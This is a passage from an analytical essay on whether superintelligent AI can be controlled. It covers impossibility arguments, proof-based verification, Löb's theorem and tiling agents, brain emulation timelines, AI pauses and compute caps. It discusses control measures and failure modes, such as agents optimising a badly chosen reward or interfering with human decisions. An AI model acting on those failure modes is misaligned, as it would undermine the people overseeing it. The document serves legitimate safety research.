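Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* that we can at best make AI safer, never completely safe, and that this isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done this for controlling superintelligence. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because people will eventually have to face it and may get only one attempt.

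Yampolskiy also argues that it is unclear what control would mean. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally might stop in the middle of a motorway, which is dangerous. At the other extreme, a car might decide where the passenger ought to go without waiting for instructions, in which case the passenger doesn't control it at all. He distinguishes two kinds of control between these extremes, which rely to different degrees on the car's interpretation of the order.

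Yampolskiy is right that anyone who promises perfect control should have to justify the promise, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between proving mathematically that something is impossible and being unable to see a way to do it. Yampolskiy aims for such a proof, but the theorems about computation only rule out methods that work for every program.

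These theorems also don't depend on intelligence. No general test can predict what HaltHarm will do, even though it is a very stupid program. Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses can be fully verified and controlled. More capable programs are usually harder to verify, but no theorem identifies a level of capability at which verification becomes impossible. His objection to partial safety is more persuasive, since a proof about the real world always depends on assumptions that could be wrong. But control, as used here, requires good reason to expect safety, which is compatible with a very small remaining risk.

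*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue similarly that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. It suggests letting AI agents with different goals keep one another in check. In its experiments, language models debated ten ethical topics while some participants deliberately argued against the emerging consensus. The open models changed their opinions more often than the proprietary ones. This is evidence about how easily language models can be persuaded, but it doesn't show that a group of superintelligences would restrain each other.

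### Can a case be too complex to verify?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims to have found a limit that no amount of computing power could overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that would let a much shorter program print it.

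Hasan treats each decision by an AI as a string *x* that contains the input, the output and the policy the output must follow. The proof makes two main assumptions about the verifier: it proves only true statements, and a computer can list all its proofs. Hasan also assumes that acceptable decisions are varied enough for some of them to be extremely complex. The theorem is that, for every sufficiently large number *n*, the verifier can't prove any statement of the form

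"*x* follows the policy, and the complexity of *x* is greater than *n*."

Suppose a verifier could prove such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. Somebody could write a program that lists the verifier's proofs until it reaches one of this form, then prints its *x*. If the program took 100,000 bits, plus 20 bits to write 1,000,000, then *x* would have a complexity of at most 100,020. The verifier would have proved something false, which contradicts the first assumption. Gregory Chaitin published the underlying argument in 1974.

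Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every acceptable decision above a given level of complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem is about proving both that a decision is acceptable and that it is complex, and the obstacle is proving the complexity. Suppose *x* is a log of a million random readings from the water tank, with the amount of water added after each, and the policy allows at most 5 units at a time. A program can check the log line by line, and the record of that check proves that the log follows the policy, however random the readings are. It may be impossible to prove that the readings are random, but safety doesn't depend on that.

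The same holds for any policy that a program can check in a finite time. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to every decision, but the program that checks those proofs is itself a fixed verifier, so the supposed limit would apply to it too. The cases that really are unprovable involve claims such as "this program will never cause harm, however long it runs", as HaltHarm shows.

### A machine that proves its own improvements

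A superintelligence would probably also change its own program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, the reward it should maximise and whatever its builders know about the environment.

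The search program tries replacement code together with possible proofs. It makes a change only when it has proved that switching now leads to a higher expected reward than keeping the present code and continuing to search, which might find something better later. Suppose the present code would earn 100 units of reward if it never changed, and the replacement would earn 120. If further searching is expected to raise the total to 130, the machine should keep searching.

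The machine can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so it can't insert an invalid step. It must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful with its axioms and the time available. This restriction is severe because whether a new learning method will help often depends on data the machine doesn't yet have. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that edits its own program, therefore replaced the proofs with tests. A proved improvement is also only one that increases the machine's reward, so a machine with a badly chosen reward would get better at pursuing the wrong goal.

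### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose a system acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. Sometimes it can prove a simple fact about the successor directly, for example that a new tank controller will never let the level exceed 95. But it can't work through every action of a cleverer successor in advance, so it needs a general argument:

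1. The successor acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

The system can't prove the second step. Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, states that if a set of axioms T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. To justify the second step, T would have to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action, including flooding a city. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that flooding a city is safe, so its proofs of safety would be worthless.

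The theorem follows from Gödel's result that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add "P is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged set of axioms implies that T doesn't prove P. But if T doesn't prove P, adding "P is false" can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged set therefore proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent set can do. So "P is false" must contradict T, which means T proves P.

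Löb's theorem shows only that the system can't use T to justify complete trust in T, not that the successor is dangerous or that T contains a mistake. Russell and colleagues listed this limit among the long-term problems of verifying systems that modify themselves.

### Partial solutions

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for ways around the problem. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors much like itself, the way tiles repeat across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that if all the agents share the same axioms, trusting a later agent means being able to prove that whatever it concludes will be true.

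One way around Löb's theorem is for each agent to use stronger axioms than its successor. Let T1 be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent using T100 can trust a successor using T99. But each successor has weaker axioms, and after a hundred generations none of the extra assumptions remain. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They also left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it can only estimate probabilities.

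*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) revives an older idea for simple cases. The first system proves that safety proofs will exist, instead of proving safety directly. This is easier if the successor's program never acts without a proof. People still have to believe that the proofs are true, as they already do whenever they rely on mathematics.

Engineers could get a similar result by keeping one proof checker outside the AI and requiring every successor to submit its actions to that checker. The AI then wouldn't need to trust its successor's reasoning. It also couldn't adopt stronger axioms without people's permission, which would limit its improvement but might be worth accepting for the sake of control.

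Other researchers study agents that work with probabilities. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport that assumes an agent knows which action its future self will consider best. If this knowledge is slightly wrong, the final guarantee is off by the same amount. The error still has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and nothing ensures that it will.

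The same research might help people decide when to trust an AI. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on tiling, says the general question is when one intelligence can trust another. It also suggests using the theory to study whether an AI would interfere with human decisions. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, Demski models human scientific progress as one idealised reasoner and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

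An emulated person who edited their own brain would face the same question without formal proofs to rely on. If each edit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging their values unnoticed, the chance of at least one such mistake in a thousand edits would be 63 percent.

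## Could either route arrive in time to matter?

Companies may build a superintelligence from trained networks before anyone builds an emulation or a verifiable symbolic system, and either may then come too late to help. Published forecasts give some idea of how likely this is.

### When might a human emulation arrive?

In his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects that if researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, a convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten more years and the human another 20 to 50, which would delay a human emulation into the 2090s at the latest. He also seems to assume further savings, since he estimates elsewhere in the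 essay that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

The first step looks much closer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that such small brains could be emulated within the decade for at most a few hundred million dollars.

Schons's dates are for the first emulations, which he expects to be generic rather than copies of particular people, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. A generic emulation would have no record of decent conduct, so the argument for trusting it is much weaker. Emulations of particular people, the kind that matter for control, would come later than his dates.

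More money could bring these dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the field's dedicated funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. It suggests that spending on the scale of AI's hundreds of billions would make a real difference but is unlikely before human-level AI exists. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work as much as people hope, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by the chemistry of tissue, and some of the skills take years to learn in the lab.

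### When might human-level AI arrive?

Forecasts for human-level AI vary widely, partly because people define it differently. The March 2025 version of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* reported that forecasters with good records gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving within one to two years and 50 percent within two to five. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave estimated arrival dates of August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version.

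The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert chose 2050, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100, and the median superforecaster chose 2047. The institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

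On the Metaculus dates, emulation would arrive about 15 years after human-level AI, even in Schons's optimistic case. On the institute's dates, the two would arrive at about the same time. So emulation comes first only if AI progress is slow and emulation goes well, and even then a faithful copy of a chosen person might not be ready.

The arrival of a verifiable symbolic superintelligence is harder to date. AI can already prove many small programs correct, and ARIA dropped its plan to train a specialised AI for such work because general models were improving so fast. But researchers can extract programs only from small networks, and nobody knows how to write a specification for most of what a superintelligence would do. If extraction and large proofs need very capable AI, this route will also finish after human-level AI arrives.

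### Why an emulation would take another year

Human-level AI could help build an emulation, but it could not make cells grow faster. The 2026 memo estimates how long the work would take if superintelligent AI removed every obstacle except the physical ones.

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and researchers need two to four batches |
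| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each mistake means scanning and emulating another brain |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

Researchers would have to do most of these steps in order. They can't test a mouse emulation without update rules, and they shouldn't destroy a human brain until the method works on mice. The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The author estimates about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. A cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys.

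The scan could be fast only if enough microscopes had already been built. The proposed one-year scan uses 16,000 microscopes, so a three-month scan would need 64,000, which would cost $11–16 billion.

A superintelligence might find a shortcut, such as simulating the molecules in a synapse instead of growing neurons. Simulation now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as an experiment, but better algorithms could reduce that cost, whereas they couldn't make real neurons mature sooner. The author still thinks researchers would need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results. A much better scanner looks less likely, because it would have to read petabytes of detail from a living brain, and no known physical signal could carry that much out without damaging the tissue. The author admits they haven't investigated this very thoroughly.

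The one-year estimate may be too short if the goal is control. Small errors in the update rules might change an emulated person's character only after months or years. Even at five times human speed, checking that an emulation's character stays stable over five subjective years would take a calendar year.

Trained networks would keep improving in the meantime, and they would already need far fewer chips to run. By the memo's calculation, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Better engineering would probably not close this gap. Brains evolved under the constraints of living cells, and much of their activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, so a faithful copy would have to reproduce a lot of work that a purpose-built AI can skip. The reason for choosing an emulation would therefore have to be that people trusted it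 more.

### Would brain research speed up ordinary AI?

Researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole one. Suppose they discovered how people learn a new fact from a single example, but still couldn't map the wiring and chemistry that make one person different from another. They couldn't emulate anybody, but AI developers could start testing the discovery in their networks right away. An emulation project that stalled halfway might therefore make AI more capable without producing any emulations.

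Salamon raised this problem in her talk on emulation as a platform for safe AI. Emulation requires better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three also speed up brain-like AI. She was unsure which technology would gain more. The update rules look like the worst case, because emulation needs them and they are also how the brain learns. A wiring map reveals less about how to build brain-like AI. Secrecy would help, but the project would have to prevent leaks for many years.

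Whether this matters depends partly on how dangerous brain-like AI would be compared with the alternatives. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes expected safety as a J-shaped curve that runs from AI designed from scratch to close copies of a person. Safety falls at first as designs become more like a brain, because they get messier and harder to align with chosen values. It rises steeply near the other end, because a close copy of a person has human values. Brain-inspired AI is at the bottom of the curve, which agrees with Bostrom's view that it is the least safe kind.

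Eth reports that Bostrom nevertheless seems to prefer AI designed from scratch to emulation. Such AI will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so humanity will have to survive its arrival even if emulations come first, and their arrival would add a second dangerous transition. Bostrom adds that even someone who thinks emulation is safer might do better to promote AI designed from scratch, because work on emulation could accidentally produce brain-inspired AI.

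Eth replies that the first transition would be fairly mild. Billions of minds of human ability already exist and none has taken over the world, so people could probably stop a dangerous emulation. Emulated researchers could then make the second transition safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of disaster is 30 percent when designed AI arrives and 5 percent when emulations arrive. If emulated researchers cut the later risk to 20 percent, the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.80), or 24 percent, and it is safer to develop emulations first. If they cut it only to 28 percent, the total is about 32 percent, which is higher than the 30 percent risk of going straight to designed AI.

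The curve looks different now that trained networks lead the field. Eth counts extensions of machine learning as AI designed from scratch, but the supposed advantage of such AI was that it would be less messy than a brain, and today's networks are very messy. Brain-inspired AI might therefore be only slightly less safe than what companies are already building, in which case the main harm from brain research would be to bring powerful AI sooner.

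Eth's solution is to fund tools that help emulation more than brain-inspired AI. He favours nanoscale probes that would record activity inside a living brain, because an emulation needs a great deal of detail while brain-inspired AI needs mainly general principles. But the probes don't exist yet, and researchers could also use them to find those principles. Eth himself counts the probes as an aid to neuroscience in general.

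### Would $100 million make much difference?

The 2026 memo estimates the spillover in an appendix that the AI model mostly drafted. It multiplies neuroscience's estimated contribution to AI progress (3 percent) by the estimated share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending that $100 million would cover (7 percent). The result is 0.21 percent of a year, or about 0.8 days, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days.

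The 3 percent figure comes partly from history. Of the 20 major innovations listed in the appendix, only two clearly drew on neuroscience, namely neural networks themselves and the convolutional networks used for images. Most of the recent ones, including the transformer, did not draw on it at all. Companies also spend far more on AI research than anyone spends on the neuroscience of computation, which would be strange if neuroscience were very useful to them. The 7 percent figure assumes that relevant neuroscience costs $1–2 billion a year, but the same appendix gives $2–4 billion a few paragraphs earlier. Using the higher amount would halve the result.

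An average is also a poor measure here, because the worry is about one rare discovery. If $100 million spent on update rules had a 1 percent chance of bringing human-level AI forward by five years, the expected effect would be 18 days. The memo allows for a breakthrough from neuroscience as a whole, but attributes its effect to emulation research only in proportion to that field's share of the spending. That understates the risk if emulation researchers study the brain's learning more directly than other neuroscientists do.

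Even one day may not be negligible compared with the benefit. The memo's author thinks the same $100 million would make emulations available about nine days sooner, and that this would be useful only in a scenario with a 1 percent probability. The expected benefit is therefore about a tenth of a day. A day less to prepare for AI and a day less to wait for emulations aren't equally important, but the comparison gives no clear case for the investment.

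### Why both routes may need a pause

In an open race, an emulation would arrive after human-level AI and cost more to run. Developers of a symbolic system would face a similar disadvantage, because a rival could release the original network while they were still extracting programs from it and looking for proofs. Their system would also lack any of the network's abilities that nobody could specify, which the rival's customers would still have.

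Both routes therefore depend on people agreeing to hold back ordinary AI for a time. Such a pause would be hard to time, because it would have to begin late enough for AI to do most of the research but early enough to avoid the risk that this AI is already beyond control.

The memo's author uses a simple model to work out how much faster emulation research would help during a pause. Suppose the pause ends at a constant monthly rate *h*, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it lasts at least *t* months is then e^(−*ht*). An emulation takes *T* months to build, and earlier funding would deliver it Δ months sooner. The funding makes the difference only if the pause ends between the earlier delivery date and the later one. For a small Δ, the probability of this is

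e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

The probability is low if the pause is fragile, since it will probably end before either date. It is also low if the pause is very stable, since it will probably outlast both. To find the maximum, we differentiate with respect to *h* and get Δe^(−*hT*)(1 − *hT*), which is zero when *h* = 1/*T*. The funding therefore matters most when the average pause is exactly as long as the building time, and it is then worth

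Δ/(eT)

where e is about 2.718. With *T* = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this is 0.3/32.6, or about 0.9 percent.

| Average length of the pause | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Value of arriving 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 4 years | 78% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

The 0.3-month figure is itself a guess. The author supposes that if human-level AI is ten years away, all emulation research done before then would save two months afterwards, and that $100 million would fund about 15 percent of that research. Most of the earlier work would save no time, because AI would quickly redo it.

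Since nobody can ensure that the pause is the ideal length, the author lowers 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent. The author then assumes a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful, a 10 percent chance that politics permits a pause if they are, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe if emulations arrive before the pause ends. Multiplied together, these figures imply that $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

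### What the model leaves out

The chance of a pause ending in any given year would vary. It might rise whenever a treaty came up for renewal, say every two years, or fall as governments got used to the treaty. The prospect of emulations could also prolong a pause by giving governments something to wait for.

Emulated researchers would also need time to produce results after they arrived. If that took a year, the pause would have to last 24 months, and the maximum value would fall to about 0.5 percent. The model also doesn't subtract the harm from faster AI or from emulations that turn out to be untrustworthy.

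The most important case left out here is a pause that starts *before* human-level AI. No superhuman AI would be available to redo earlier work, so early funding could matter much more. If emulation would take 20 years in such a world and a large programme could shorten that by two years (*T* = 240 and Δ = 24 months), the maximum is about 4 percent. But the pause would have to last for decades, which would be hard for any agreement to sustain.

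The calls of 2026 to slow AI development were much more modest. In September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed control, according to the news agency ANI. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed later that month never to "stifle" AI. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, but only for two weeks. A slower pace could give researchers time to verify more of the software that AI runs on, but would not by itself provide the year or more that an emulation requires.

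### Limiting computing power instead

Aguirre proposes a longer-lasting restraint in *Keep the Future Human*. Governments would cap the total computing that goes into any AI system, including its training, at 10^27 operations, and its speed in use at 10^20 operations a second. No model had reached the first cap when he wrote. Developers of systems that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

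Governments could enforce the caps through hardware. Few companies make advanced chips, and those chips could require a regularly renewed licence, much like the tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest. The time a chip takes to answer a signal from a known station could also show roughly where it is, because the reply can't travel faster than light.

Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI" under these caps. People would make the important decisions, and guarantees would limit what the system does on its own. Formal proof would supply some of those guarantees, starting with simple properties such as a person's ability to shut the system down. He thinks the caps would make transparent designs more competitive. A system built from many understandable parts takes more engineering than one enormous network, and companies have little reason to do that engineering while they can buy more computing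 power instead. If the law limits how much they can use, careful engineering becomes the practical way to improve a product.

This suits the symbolic route better than a pause alone would. Developers could sell verified tools from the start, and each would be useful even if nobody built a symbolic superintelligence. Aguirre doesn't want one built soon in any case. He believes people could not control a superintelligence, though he sees some hope for a carefully constructed system with provable safety properties.

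The caps would complicate emulation. Aguirre converts the speed limit to roughly 100,000 H100 chips. If regulators counted the chips' full capacity, five emulations working together as one system would reach the limit, so a superintelligence made of thousands of cooperating copies would be illegal. Regulators could exempt emulations, but they would then have to make sure nobody used the exempt chips to run ordinary AI.

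The caps would also weaken as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, in five years developers could use 10^27 operations to do what takes about 10^29 today. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps, while cheaper chips made violations harder to detect. Aguirre accepts this but argues that the plan would still gain valuable time.

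### Could emulated researchers build the safe system?

Salamon and Shulman saw emulation as a step towards safe AI rather than an end point, because emulated researchers can also design AI faster than biological ones. A world with emulations must eventually either build safe AI or somehow stop AI research.

Salamon argued that emulated researchers might have an advantage because they would speed up along with computers. Human researchers stay the same while computers improve, so dangerous experiments become easier every year. Emulated researchers would hardly notice computers getting faster, and would have more time to understand each generation of AI before the next.

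Eth hopes that builders would choose especially intelligent and ethical people to emulate, and that they could give AI far more feedback about human values than biological people can. He relies on Hanson's figure of a thousand times human speed. At the memo's figure of five times, a four-year lead over rivals would give emulated researchers 20 years of thought, which is useful but far less than the thousands of years Salamon imagined. Eth concedes that the competitive economy Hanson describes could lead firms to neglect safety.

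The two routes might be combined by having emulated researchers write specifications for a symbolic system. The emulations would supply the human judgement that formal proof lacks, and the proofs would let people check a powerful mind's work, which emulation alone does not allow. If the system scheduled hospital operations, an emulated doctor could spend several subjective years looking for plans that satisfied the specification but that no decent doctor would accept. Operators could also give the same English requirement to emulations of several doctors and compare their formal versions. A proof checker would test the final proofs, and living doctors and patients could read the specification and reject it. A slightly unfaithful emulation would do less harm in this role than in charge of the hospital, since it would only make proposals.

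This would help most with omissions that someone could find by thinking longer. It would do little to settle disagreements about values, such as how much risk to one patient justifies a benefit to others, because an emulated doctor has no more authority on such questions than a living one. More thinking time also doesn't supply missing facts. If nobody has measured how a drug affects pregnant women, an emulation can't deduce it, and if the world model relies on the emulation's guess, a valid proof could still be misleading.

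Living experts can already do the same work, and they cost much less. An emulation's main advantage would be speed on problems that one mind has to understand as a whole, where five people can't replace one person working five times as long. For most specifications, a team of people with AI assistants looks more practical. Such teams will probably have to start without emulations, because the software that needs protecting from AI is already in use.

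Proofs could also help people control emulations. A verified operating system could keep an emulation off the internet, and verified hardware could make it harder for a thief to copy one. These measures would protect both the emulated person and everyone else, but they couldn't show whether that person's advice was honest.
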